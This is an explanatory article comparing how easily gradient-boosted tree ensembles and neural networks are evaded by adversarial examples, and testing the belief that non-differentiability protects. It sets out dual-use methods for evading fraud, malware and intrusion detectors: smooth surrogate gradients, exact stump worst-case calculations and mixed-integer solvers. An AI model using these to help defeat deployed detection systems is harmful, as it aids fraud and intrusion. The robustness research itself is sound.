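# How easily boosted trees are evaded compared with neural networks, and whether non-differentiability protects a model

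## What boosted trees are, and why they were thought hard to evade

Gradient-boosted decision trees, or boosted trees, are machine-learning models that classify an input by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. XGBoost and LightGBM are common implementations. Companies use these models for tasks such as fraud and malware detection, where an attacker gains if, for example, a fraudulent payment passes for an ordinary one. Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the interesting cases are those where the change is slight.

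Most research on evasion concerns neural networks, and the standard attacks on networks follow a gradient. Boosted trees have no useful gradient, so they can seem harder to fool, though this may be true only for gradient-based attacks.

### Trees and sums of trees

A decision tree is a branching series of threshold tests. Each test compares a single feature of the input with a fixed number, the result picks a branch, and every path ends in a leaf that holds a value. Boosting grows trees one after another, fitting each new tree to reduce the error that the sum of the earlier ones still makes. The score of the finished model is

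$$M(x)=\sum_{T}\sum_{L\in T} v_L\,\mathbb{1}[x\in L],$$

where $T$ runs over the trees, $L$ over the leaves of a tree, $v_L$ is the value in the leaf, and the indicator is 1 if $x$ ends up in that leaf and 0 otherwise. With two classes, the sign of $M(x)$ is the decision. A random forest has much the same form, except that its trees do not correct each other: training grows them separately and the model averages them or lets them vote. "Tree ensemble" covers both kinds.

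Suppose a toy detector has two features, each scaled from 0 to 1, and two trees. The first tree gives −0.5 if $x_1<0.6$; otherwise it gives +0.3 if $x_2<0.4$ and +0.9 if not. The second gives −0.2 if $x_2<0.7$ and +0.4 if not. The input (0.8, 0.5) scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is positive, so the detector flags it. Lowering $x_1$ from 0.8 to 0.61 leaves the score unchanged, but lowering it to 0.59 drops the score to −0.7. The model is piecewise-constant, meaning its score is constant within each region of input space and jumps at the borders.

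A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. A small change in the input usually produces a small change in the output. The calculus used to train the network also gives the slope of its error with respect to every input feature, which an attacker can use.

### Attacks that follow the gradient

The simplest such attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Write $J(\theta,x,y)$ for the loss, a number that grows as the model with parameters $\theta$ does worse on input $x$ with true label $y$. The attack computes

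$$x_{\text{adv}}=x+\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The attack determines whether raising or lowering each feature increases the loss, then moves every feature by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases it. A linear model is the easiest place to see why this works so well. If the model has $n$ features and its weights have average size $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of features even though no single feature moves by more than $\epsilon$. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, one step with $\epsilon=0.25$ (pixels run from 0 to 1) made a maxout network, a type of neural network, misclassify 89.4% of the altered images.

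Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define a set $\mathcal S$ of allowed perturbations and look for the one that makes the loss largest. Each round is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big),$$

where $L$ is again the loss, $\alpha$ is a step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. FGSM is the one-step case. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The claim concerns attackers of that kind, and networks.

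PGD fails on the toy detector because the score is flat around (0.8, 0.5). The gradient there is zero, so its sign is also zero, and the attack returns the input unchanged. An evaluator who counted only successful attacks would record a perfect defence.

### How to say how robust a model is

The minimal perturbation of an input is the smallest change that alters the model's decision. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, formulate it as minimising the distance $d(x,x')$ subject to $m(x)\neq m(x')$, where $m$ is the classifier and $x'$ is the altered input. In the toy detector, the minimal perturbation is a change of just over 0.2 in $x_1$. Changing $x_2$ alone does not alter the decision, because it can lower the score only to +0.1.

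Which change is smallest depends on how distance is measured, and four measures are in common use. The table shows all four for two changes, one that moves ten features by 0.1 each and one that moves a single feature by 0.5.

| Distance | What it measures | Ten features by 0.1 | One feature by 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | number of features changed | 10 | 1 |
| L1 | sum of the changes | 1.0 | 0.5 |
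| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The spread-out change is larger by L0 and L1 but smaller by L2 and L-infinity. A model can therefore be robust by one measure and fragile by another, and the ranking of two models can reverse depending on the measure used. The feature scale matters too, because a change of 0.1 is much larger relative to a feature that runs from 0 to 1 than to one that runs from 0 to 1,000.

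Many experiments instead fix a budget, $\epsilon$, which is the largest change the attacker may make, measured by a stated distance metric. The robust error is then the share of test inputs that the model misclassifies either unchanged or after some change within the budget. When an attack fails on an input, a better attack might still succeed, so the error measured by running attacks is a lower bound on the robust error.

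What the attacker knows also matters. An attacker with white-box access has the whole model. One with black-box access can only submit inputs and observe outputs, which are sometimes scores and sometimes only the predicted label, as in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016). People often use "white-box attack" to mean "gradient attack", which is harmless for neural networks but misleading for trees. An attacker with white-box access to a boosted tree model can learn a great deal by reading every threshold and leaf value, even though none of these is a gradient.

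### Gradient masking

Papernot and colleagues use the term gradient masking for defences that leave a model without useful gradients, such as replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. They warn that such models often remain vulnerable to adversarial examples made on a smoothed version of the same model. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) defines the term more broadly, to include gradients that are too small, too noisy or wrongly directed, whether or not the defender intended this. Under both definitions, masking makes gradient-based attacks fail without removing the adversarial examples.

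This can happen to networks by accident. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) describes gradient-descent attacks on detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker could only add keywords to a file, since removing content tends to break it. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary. Neural networks appeared much more robust because their output was nearly flat far from the decision boundary, so for many malicious files the descent stopped after a few steps or never began. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards files resembling harmless ones, the descent had a direction to follow, and the attack evaded the networks far more often.

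That is a smooth model with a gradient close to zero. A boosted tree model's gradient is exactly zero almost everywhere, so the same suspicion applies more strongly. Biggio and colleagues expected their attack to extend to decision trees with a suitable search heuristic in place of the gradient.

### The belief that non-differentiability protects

There is a respectable case for expecting trees to resist evasion. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on networks behaving too linearly, which lets many tiny changes add up, and they suggested that more nonlinear models could resist. A tree is about as nonlinear as a model gets. A nudge that crosses no threshold has no effect at all, so hundreds of tiny nudges need not accumulate as they do in a linear model. (This holds better for one tree than for a thousand, which between them may have a threshold close to almost any input.)

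The other argument is that trees lack the gradient that attackers use. Defences that hid a neural network's gradient kept failing because the gradient was still there and attackers found ways to approximate it. On this view, the usual objection to masking does not apply to trees, because they have no gradient to approximate.

Few people seem to have stated the belief outright in print. The closest thing to an origin is a remark in *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016), which tested whether adversarial examples made on one model also fool another. Examples transferred less readily between two decision trees, or two nearest-neighbour classifiers, than between two logistic regression models, and the paper suggested that this robustness "could simply stem from their non-differentiability". The remark is a single hedged sentence about transfer, and it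 concerns single trees rather than boosted ones. The same paper found that examples made on other types of model fooled decision trees more easily than any other target.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* that people might believe tree models are more robust than deep networks because trees are non-smooth, non-differentiable and sometimes interpretable. They raised the idea in order to reject it, and didn't name anyone who believed it.

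The clearest example of the view that non-differentiability protects a model is *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, also from 2019. Ding, Wang and colleagues replaced the last layers of a trained image network with a random forest. They credit the forest with a "security property thanks to the non-differentiability of random forests" and report that the hybrid completely defends against white-box attacks. They also argue that this differs from hiding gradients, for the reason given above. Huan Zhang is a co-author of both 2019 papers.

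The white-box result is weaker than it sounds. Carlini and Wagner's attack is strong, but it works by descending a gradient, so any model without a gradient would have stopped it. Ding and colleagues also tried attacks that need no gradient, so their case does not rest on this test alone. But they set aside Kantchelian and colleagues' attack on tree ensembles because, they said, it handles regression trees and theirs were classification trees. This is a weak reason, since a vote of classification trees is also a sum of leaf values. A better reason to doubt that the attack would carry over directly is that their forest takes a network's internal activations as input, not the pixels. Their model was also a random forest, so even their paper, the plainest statement of the belief, is not about boosted trees.

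A narrower version of the claim is still made. Zaman and Shahzad (2026), in *SHIELD-IDS*, added XGBoost and LightGBM to a system that detects network intrusions, partly because such models are "structurally opaque to gradient-based adversaries". This is literally correct. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) also notes that gradient methods do not apply to step functions, but it proposes an attack that does. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) states that XGBoost does not admit the gradient attacks FGSM and PGD, and also finds it highly susceptible to a random search guided by the model's scores. It is therefore doubtful that a model is hard to evade just because gradient attacks do not run on it. Zaman and Shahzad's experiment cannot support that inference, because they aimed their own attacks at the neural network and the random forest in their system and give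 no accuracy under attack for either boosted model alone. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, drew the more cautious conclusion that most robustness tests are incompatible with tree ensembles, which leaves widely used models under-tested.

The belief that boosted trees are hard to evade has coexisted with evidence against it almost from the start. Kantchelian and colleagues released their exact study in September 2015. They called attacks on tree ensembles an open problem until then, and found boosted trees consistently the least robust of the models they compared. The remark about non-differentiability came eight months later. By 2026, researchers could expect trees to be easy to evade. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of intrusion detectors, includes the sentence "We did not expect the trees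 to hold up this well", and explains that dedicated attacks were known to evade tree ensembles.

### Three questions that need different evidence

Boosted trees are brittle if their minimal perturbations, the smallest input changes that alter a prediction, are tiny for most inputs. A single attack that succeeds with tiny changes on most inputs is enough to show this. Failed attacks prove little, because they may have missed a small change that works, so showing that the trees are not brittle takes an exact search. This uses a solver that either finds the minimal perturbation or proves that none exists within a set size limit.

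A fair comparison of how brittle boosted trees and neural networks are needs the same data, the same distance measure and attacks of similar strength. An ordinary attack finds a perturbation that works, but not necessarily the smallest one, so it can overstate the distance to the nearest evasion. Using an exact solver on the trees and an ordinary attack on the network therefore biases the result against the trees, while using only gradient attacks on both biases it heavily in the trees' favour.

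Whether non-differentiability has any effect of its own is harder to test than either. A minimal perturbation is defined by the model's decisions, not its gradients, so non-differentiability could affect robustness proper only by changing where the decision boundaries lie. Trees and networks differ in many other ways that could move those boundaries: trees test one feature at a time, are trained by choosing splits greedily, and are usually applied to tables rather than images. Any of these could explain why trees turned out more or less fragile than networks. A clean test would switch differentiability on or off while leaving the model's decisions almost unchanged.

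## Mathematical arguments: why a zero gradient does not mean a distant boundary

The gradient at a point describes how the score responds to infinitely small changes in the input. The distance to the decision boundary depends on where the label changes, which can be well outside the neighbourhood the gradient describes.

In a linear model, the gradient helps determine the distance to the boundary. If the score is $f(x)=w\cdot x+c$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, and the smallest L-infinity change that brings the score to zero is $|f(x)|/\lVert w\rVert_1$, the size of the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For a given score, a smaller gradient therefore means a more distant boundary. Something similar holds for any smooth model whose gradient stays small over a whole region, because the difference in score between two points equals the gradient added up along the path between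 them. This reasoning fails for tree models because their score changes only at jumps, where the gradient does not exist, and the gradient is zero everywhere else.

### Ten pixels, two models

In a simple example, a model made of ten one-split trees, known as decision stumps, scores an input of ten pixels, each with a value from 0 (blank) to 1 (full ink). Each stump tests a different pixel and adds 0.2 to the score if the pixel is below a threshold, and −0.25 otherwise. A blank input scores 2.0. Every pixel that crosses its threshold lowers the score by 0.45, so four crossings leave 0.2 and the fifth brings the score to −0.25. An attacker therefore has to change five pixels, and the thresholds determine by how much.

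| At the blank input | Thresholds at 0.02 | Thresholds at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Minimal L0 change | 5 | 5 |
| Minimal L1 change | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| Minimal L2 change | about 0.045 | about 1.12 |
| Minimal L-infinity change | 0.02 | 0.5 |

In an image with 256 grey levels, a change of 0.02 is about five levels, which few people would notice, while a change of 0.5 turns a blank pixel mid-grey. Yet the two models have the same score and gradient at the blank input, so an attack that uses only those two quantities cannot distinguish them. An evaluator who reads a zero gradient as a sign of safety would rate both models equally safe, although one boundary is 25 times as far away as the other.

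### Smoothing the steps

On paper it is easy to switch non-differentiability off while leaving the decisions almost alone. Replace each step by a sigmoid, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The score becomes

$$F_\alpha(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{10}\big(0.2-0.45\,\sigma(\alpha(x_i-b))\big),$$

where $b$ is the threshold and $\alpha$ sets how steep the sigmoid is. This function is differentiable everywhere, as many times as one likes.

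If a pixel lies a distance $m$ from its threshold, the sigmoid differs from the step by less than $e^{-\alpha m}$. If all ten pixels are at least that far from their thresholds, the smooth model's score differs from the stump model's by less than $4.5e^{-\alpha m}$. The stump model's score is always at least 0.2 from zero, so the labels must agree once $\alpha m$ exceeds about 3.1. With $\alpha=1{,}000$, the two models give the same label to every input that has no pixel within 0.0032 of its threshold. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, prove a bound of the same form for a much larger system, a games-console emulator whose hard switches they replace with soft ones.

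The table shows what happens to the model with thresholds at 0.02 as the sigmoids steepen.

| Steepness $\alpha$ | Gradient per pixel at the blank input | Minimal L-infinity change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | −4.7 | 0.0178 |
| 1,000 | −0.0000009 | 0.0198 |
| 10,000 | about $-6\times10^{-84}$ | 0.0200 |
| Step function | 0 | 0.02 |

As $\alpha$ grows, the gradient shrinks to almost nothing while the boundary hardly moves. At $\alpha=10{,}000$ the gradient is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so a computer using it would return exactly zero even though the model is smooth. Almost the same points evade the stumps and the smooth model. For instance, raising five pixels to 0.024 evades both the stumps and the smooth model with $\alpha=1{,}000$.

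Non-differentiability itself therefore does not make the model more robust here. The gradient attack fails because the score is flat around the input, and a differentiable function can be just as flat.

An attacker who can read the thresholds can also choose the steepness. Even if the target is a hard step, the attacker can build a copy with $\alpha=100$ and follow its gradient. The steepness needs some tuning. Maier and colleagues show that a very steep soft switch has almost no gradient away from the switching point, while a very shallow one has a weak gradient that barely varies. Other stand-ins have gradients that fade more slowly than the sigmoid's. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which is about training trees, not attacking them, proposes $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{z}{1+|z|}+1\big)$. In the ten-pixel model with $\alpha=1{,}000$, this function would give a gradient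 of about −0.5 per pixel at the blank input, where the sigmoid gives less than a millionth. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses smooth stand-ins in the same way against networks with non-differentiable parts.

Lucic, Haned and colleagues (2019), in *FOCUS*, applied the idea to real tree ensembles. They wanted to explain decisions to the people affected, for example by finding how much more income would have secured a loan, which is the same problem as finding a minimal perturbation. Their method builds a smooth copy of the model by replacing every split in every tree with a sigmoid, multiplying the sigmoids along each path, and weighting each leaf by the result. As the sigmoids become steeper, the copy approaches the original model. The method descends the gradient of the copy and checks each candidate on the original. It found a label-changing input for every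 instance in all 42 settings, which covered single trees, random forests and trees boosted with AdaBoost, an older boosting method. The perfect score partly reflects tuning, because Lucic and colleagues chose the steepness and other settings partly so that every instance would succeed, but each of those inputs does change the original model's label. For the boosted models, the average Euclidean distance ranged from 0.028 on a dataset of shopping visits to 0.188 on one of wine quality, with all features scaled from 0 to 1. The copy gave a usable gradient in every case, but the boundary was much closer in some than in others.

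### The exact worst case for one-split trees

For stumps the attacker does not need a gradient, or even a search. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, show how to compute the worst case exactly. Write the score of $T$ stumps as

$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x),\qquad f_t(x)=w_l^{(t)}+w_r^{(t)}\,\mathbb{1}[x_{c_t}\ge b_t],$$

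so that stump $t$ compares feature $c_t$ with threshold $b_t$ and adds $w_r^{(t)}$ once the feature reaches it. Let $y$ be the true label, +1 or −1. The product $yF(x)$ is positive when the model is right, and the attacker wants to make it as small as possible without moving any feature by more than $\epsilon$.

Each stump reads one feature. An L-infinity budget lets every feature move by up to $\epsilon$, whatever the others do. The minimum of the sum is therefore the sum of the minimums:

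$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon} yF(x+\delta)=\sum_{k}\;\min_{|\delta_k|\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{t:\,c_t=k} y f_t(x+\delta).$$

What remains is one short problem per feature. Start the feature at its lowest allowed value, sort the thresholds within reach, pass them in order while adding up the jumps, and note where the running total is lowest. Suppose a pixel at 0 can rise to 0.2 and has thresholds at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15, where the score jumps by +0.3, −0.5 and +0.1. The running totals are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, so the attacker should stop at 0.10. (An attack that accepted only improvements, and moved in small steps, would never get past 0.05.)

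Sorting is the slowest part, so the calculation takes $O(T\log T)$ time per input. An evasion exists within the budget exactly when the final total is zero or less, and it can be read from the stopping points. In the ten-pixel model with thresholds at 0.02, the worst-case score stays at 2.0 for any smaller budget and drops to −2.5 once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.02, because all ten pixels can then cross without needing a larger budget than one pixel would. Repeating the calculation for each budget at which a new threshold comes into reach gives the minimal perturbation in $O(T^2\log T)$ time.

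In this case, the step structure that defeats gradient attacks also makes an optimal attack easy to find. The corresponding exact problem for neural networks is NP-complete, which roughly means that a proposed solution is quick to check but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

How easy the problem is depends on the distance measure. Under L1 or L2, the features share one budget, so changing one leaves less for the rest. *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proves that the exact question is then NP-complete even for stumps. The proof uses the knapsack problem, in which one has to pack enough value into a bag without exceeding a weight limit. Each feature is an item, the distance to its threshold gives the weight, and the drop in score is the value. The problem is easy again under L0, because the attacker can rank the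 features by the largest drop each can cause and change the top few.

Deeper trees test several features, so the problem no longer splits by feature. Andriushchenko and Hein get a quick bound by finding the worst input within the budget for each tree separately and adding up the results. The worst inputs for different trees may contradict each other, which makes the bound pessimistic. It can prove that an input is safe, but not that an evasion exists. On eight datasets, with ordinarily trained trees of depth 4, the bound overstated the robust error by 0.1 to 10.4 percentage points.

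### Why the general problem is hard, and why that protects little

Kantchelian and colleagues prove that finding an evasion of a general tree ensemble is NP-complete. They do this by translating 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into trees. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", and the task is to find truth values that satisfy all of them.

In the translation, feature $x_i$ is above 0.5 if variable $i$ is true. Each of the $n$ clauses becomes a tree that tests its three variables in turn. Exactly one combination of truth values makes a clause false, and the leaf for that combination has the value $-n$. Every other leaf has the value +1. An input that satisfies all the clauses scores $n$, and an input that violates at least one scores at most $-n+(n-1)=-1$. Finding an input with a positive score therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. The proof does not depend on distance,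 because in such an ensemble it is hard to find any input of the other class, whether near or far.

This NP-completeness result is about the hardest ensembles, and a logic puzzle written as trees is unlike a model fitted to data. An attacker on a fraud detector can easily find inputs of the other class, since any ordinary payment will do. The attacker also needs only a small enough change, which can be much easier to find than the smallest one. Kantchelian and colleagues remark that ensembles from common training methods may be easy to evade in practice, and a mixed-integer solver did find minimal perturbations for their ordinary boosted model of 1,000 trees. Exact checking is also NP-complete for neural networks, yet attackers still fool them.

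One of their results shows that retraining can make a model easier to evade by some distances even when its optimal evasion is hard to find. They retrained a boosted model on evasions that changed only a few pixels, and after a day the solver was still searching for the optimal evasion of the new model. Yet the best evasions they had found for it were smaller than those for the original model by three of the four distances, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

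The hardness also depends on the spacing of the thresholds. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) studies boosted models in which any two trees that test the same feature have thresholds more than twice the attacker's budget apart. Changing a feature within that budget can then affect at most one tree. With this spacing, an exact L-infinity check takes polynomial time, though the problem remains NP-hard for other norms. The check is meant to help defenders certify their models, but the same calculation would give an attacker the best evasion. Computational hardness measures how difficult it is to determine a model's robustness, for defenders and attackers alike.

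### Why training puts thresholds close to the data

The ten-pixel example doesn't show whether training produces thresholds more like 0.02 or more like 0.5. A standard tree learner tries many combinations of feature and threshold, each of which splits the training examples at a node into two groups, and keeps the split with the best score. Chen and colleagues explain that the score depends only on which examples fall into each group. Classical trees measure how well the groups separate the labels, and boosting software measures the reduction in its loss, but neither score depends on how far the examples are from the threshold. A threshold very close to some examples therefore scores the same as one in the middle of a wide gap if both produce the same groups.

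Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with ten points in a plane. A horizontal split classifies eight of them correctly and a vertical split seven, so ordinary training selects the horizontal one. But the points lie close to the horizontal line. If an attacker can move each point within a small square around it, the horizontal split's accuracy falls from 0.8 to 0, while the vertical split's stays at 0.7. They constructed the example to make this point, so it shows that ordinary training can select a bad split, but not how often that happens.

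Andriushchenko and Hein examined the thresholds of boosted trees trained to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST. More than 80% of MNIST pixels are either 0 or 1, and the ordinary model put thresholds arbitrarily close to both values. This is probably because it is often most useful to check whether a pixel contains any ink, which requires a threshold just above 0. Training that accounts for distance instead put nearly all the thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. The two versions of the ten-pixel model simplify these two outcomes.

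### What this means for the local linearity hypothesis

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the brittleness of neural networks to local linearity. Around a typical input, a network behaves almost like a linear function, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in the output. As evidence, they showed that a network's outputs followed nearly straight segments along the attack direction, and that the wrong label persisted over a wide range of step sizes instead of appearing in isolated pockets. They argue that designing networks to be fairly linear makes them easier to train but also easier to perturb.

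They also note that networks could in principle do better. A network with a hidden layer can represent a function that is constant near each training point but differs from one point to another, although ordinary training does not require this. A tree ensemble automatically represents such a function, except for inputs exactly on a threshold. The ten-pixel model with thresholds at 0.02 does too, but it is still fragile, because being constant around an input helps only if the constant region is wide.

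Kantchelian and colleagues contrast their result with the linearity account, since their boosted trees were extremely nonlinear and even easier to evade than their neural network. This result refutes the claim that a model must be locally linear to be brittle, but linearity could still be what makes neural networks brittle, because two kinds of model can fail for different reasons.

The reasons may also be more similar than they look. In a linear model, the output shifts in proportion to $\epsilon$ and to the number of features moved. In a sum of stumps, it shifts by the total of the jumps within reach, and those jumps do not shrink with $\epsilon$ as long as the thresholds stay within reach. Moving one pixel of the ten-pixel model from 0 to 0.02 lowers the score by 0.45, as it would in a linear model with a slope of 22.5. With thresholds at 0.5, the equivalent slope is 0.9. In both kinds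 of model, the attacker uses many small contributions that add up across features, and these can come from steps as well as slopes.

The evidence on whether neural networks are approximately linear is mixed. Networks built from common piecewise-linear units divide input space into regions and are exactly linear within each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that inputs and their FGSM adversarial examples lie in different regions, and that the network is more nonlinear in the attack direction than in a random one. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation. That seems too strong, since a network can be roughly linear along a path that crosses many regions, and the explanation requires only rough linearity. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that a single gradient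 step flips the output of fully connected networks with random weights, as approximate linearity would predict. However, the proof does not cover trained networks, whose weights are not random.

Isoperimetry is a geometric argument that, roughly, most points of a large region in a space with many dimensions lie close to its surface. According to the same 2022 paper, this can explain why adversarial examples are so common, but not why a method as simple as FGSM finds them. The argument does not involve gradients, so where its assumptions about the data hold, it applies to boosted trees as well as to networks. A missing gradient makes some searches for adversarial examples fail, but it does not change how far inputs are from the decision boundary.

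### What the mathematics leaves open

None of these arguments establishes how far a typical input is from a trained model's boundary. That distance depends on the data and on where training puts the thresholds, and it can vary a great deal even when little else changes. Andriushchenko and Hein trained boosted stumps in the ordinary way on two pairs of traffic signs and computed the exact robust error for L-infinity changes of up to 8/255. The error rose from 1.1% on unchanged images to 9.9% in the worst case for telling a 100 speed limit from a roadworks sign, and from 11.3% to 53.7% for telling a 30 limit from a 70 limit. Both models are sums of steps with a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so one could not have predicted from their mathematical form which was more fragile.

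## Exact measurement of the smallest change that fools each model

Kantchelian and colleagues found a way to measure the exact distance to a trained tree ensemble's decision boundary. They rewrote the search for the minimal perturbation as a mixed-integer linear program, which is an optimisation problem with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables restricted to whole numbers. General-purpose solvers for such programs already existed because industry uses them for jobs like scheduling.

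### Turning trees into a program

Although an attacker can set each feature to any real number, only finitely many values need to be checked. If the trees together compare a feature with $K$ thresholds, the thresholds divide its range into $K+1$ intervals, and moving the feature within an interval doesn't change the model's output. The only values worth trying are the original value and, for every other interval, the edge closest to the original value.

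The program has a variable $p$ for each distinct threshold test, equal to 1 if the altered input passes the test and 0 if it fails. Trees that contain the same test share one variable, so the solver can't count the test as passed in one tree and failed in another. The program also has a variable $l$ for each leaf, equal to 1 if the altered input reaches that leaf. A boosted model of 1,000 trees of depth 4 has up to 15,000 tests and 16,000 leaves.

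Kantchelian and colleagues illustrate the constraints with a single tree that has four leaves. It first tests whether $x_0<2$. If so, it tests whether $x_0<1$, and gives −2 if that is true and 1 if not. If $x_0$ is 2 or more, it tests whether $x_1<1$, and gives −1 if that is true and 2 if not. The input (0, 3) therefore scores −2. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ stand for the three tests and $l_1$ to $l_4$ for the leaves, in the order just given. The smallest number of features that an attacker has to change is the solution of

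$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{minimise}\quad & 1-p_1+p_2\\
\text{subject to}\quad & p_1\le p_0\\
& l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1\\
& l_1+l_2=p_0=1-(l_3+l_4)\\
& l_1\le p_1\le 1-l_2\\
& l_3\le p_2\le 1-l_4\\
& -2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The constraint $p_1\le p_0$ holds because any number below 1 is also below 2. The next four lines make exactly one leaf active, the one that the tests lead to. The last line requires the label to change, so the score, which starts at −2, must reach zero or more. The objective counts the features that must have changed, which are $x_0$ if it is no longer below 1 and $x_1$ if it is now below 1. One solution raises $x_0$ from 0 to 1, which gives a score of 1. Raising $x_0$ to 2 also works and also counts as one change.

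Other distances need a different objective. For L2 it is $4-3p_0-p_1+4p_2$, the squared length of the change. Moving $x_0$ to 1 then gives an objective value of 1 and moving it to 2 gives 4, so the two changes no longer tie. For L-infinity, the program includes an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in every feature, and minimises that variable. In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf constraints, and the changed-label constraint sums the leaf values of all the trees. An evaluator can also add constraints that keep the altered input realistic, for example that exactly one of several mutually exclusive yes/no features is on.

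A solver begins by letting the $p$ variables take fractional values. This makes the problem easy, but the resulting distance is usually too small, because no real input half-passes a test. The solver then picks a test and solves the problem twice more, once with the test fixed as passed and once as failed, and goes on splitting in this way. If the optimistic distance for a branch is already no better than an evasion in hand, the solver drops the branch. When no branches remain, the best evasion found is the smallest one that exists, up to a small numerical tolerance. (A feature that has to fall strictly below a threshold has no smallest change, so Kantchelian and colleagues go 0.0001 past it.)

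The problem is NP-complete in general, and solving times vary enormously. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) reports average times per input of 0.012 seconds for a boosted model trained on breast-cancer data, 23 seconds for one that distinguishes two handwritten digits, and 68 minutes for one trained on HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset.

### Seven models and two digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used the method to compare seven ordinarily trained models on telling 2s from 6s in MNIST. The training set had 11,876 images and the test set 1,990, each with 784 pixels scaled from 0 to 1. They chose the task partly because each pixel is a feature that can vary independently. They took 100 test images that every model classified correctly and looked for the smallest change to each image that would fool each model, under L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

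| Model | Size | Test error | Distances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | 1,000 trees of depth 4 | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest | 80 trees of depth up to 22 | 0.20% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | linear | 1.5% | exact |
| Shallow maxout model | 30 linear classifiers per class | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network | hidden layers of 60, 60 and 30 tanh units | 0.25% | best found |
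| RBF support vector machine | not applicable | 0.25% | best found |

The maxout model scores each class by the highest output among its 30 linear classifiers, then compares the two scores. The RBF machine scores an input by its similarity to selected training images, measured with a radial basis function, which is a bell-shaped function of distance. Apart from the two linear models, the models have practically the same accuracy, since 0.25% of the test set is five images and 0.20% is four.

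Both tree ensembles ranked lowest on all four distances, and Kantchelian and colleagues describe the L1 and L2 changes needed to evade them as negligible. The RBF machine was apparently the hardest to evade, while the neural network and the maxout model were very similar. Of the two linear models, the one with the L1 penalty was clearly easier to evade. This penalty pushes most weights to zero and leaves large ones on a few pixels, so small changes to those pixels shift the output a lot.

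The study presents these distances as box plots. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* reports that the minimal L-infinity change averaged 0.057, or about 15 of 256 grey levels, for an ordinary boosted model on the same two digits. For a boosted model that had to tell all ten digits apart, which gives an attacker more wrong labels to aim for, it averaged 0.011, less than three levels, over 50 images.

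The number of trees alone does not explain why these models are fragile. Chen and colleagues used the same exact method on single, ordinarily trained trees and found that the smallest L-infinity change that fools them averages 0.173 on breast-cancer data and 0.060 on diabetes data. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* reports 0.210 and 0.049 for boosted models, so boosting was associated with a larger distance on the breast-cancer data and a smaller one on the diabetes data.

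### What an exact value on one side can prove

The tanh network and the RBF machine are hard to express as mixed-integer linear programs, so Kantchelian and colleagues estimated the smallest change by attacking them. They used projected gradient descent for L1, L2 and L-infinity. For L0 they changed one pixel at a time, trying a grid of values at each step. Like any attack, these may overstate the smallest change.

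Suppose that the exact minimum for the trees on some image is 0.05 and the best attack on the network needs 0.10. The network's true minimum could be 0.10 or 0.03. If the attack had found an evasion at 0.03, the network would certainly be easier to fool on that image. Exact values for trees combined with attacks on a network can therefore prove only that the network is more brittle. Kantchelian and colleagues' result suggests that the trees are more brittle, which this method cannot prove.

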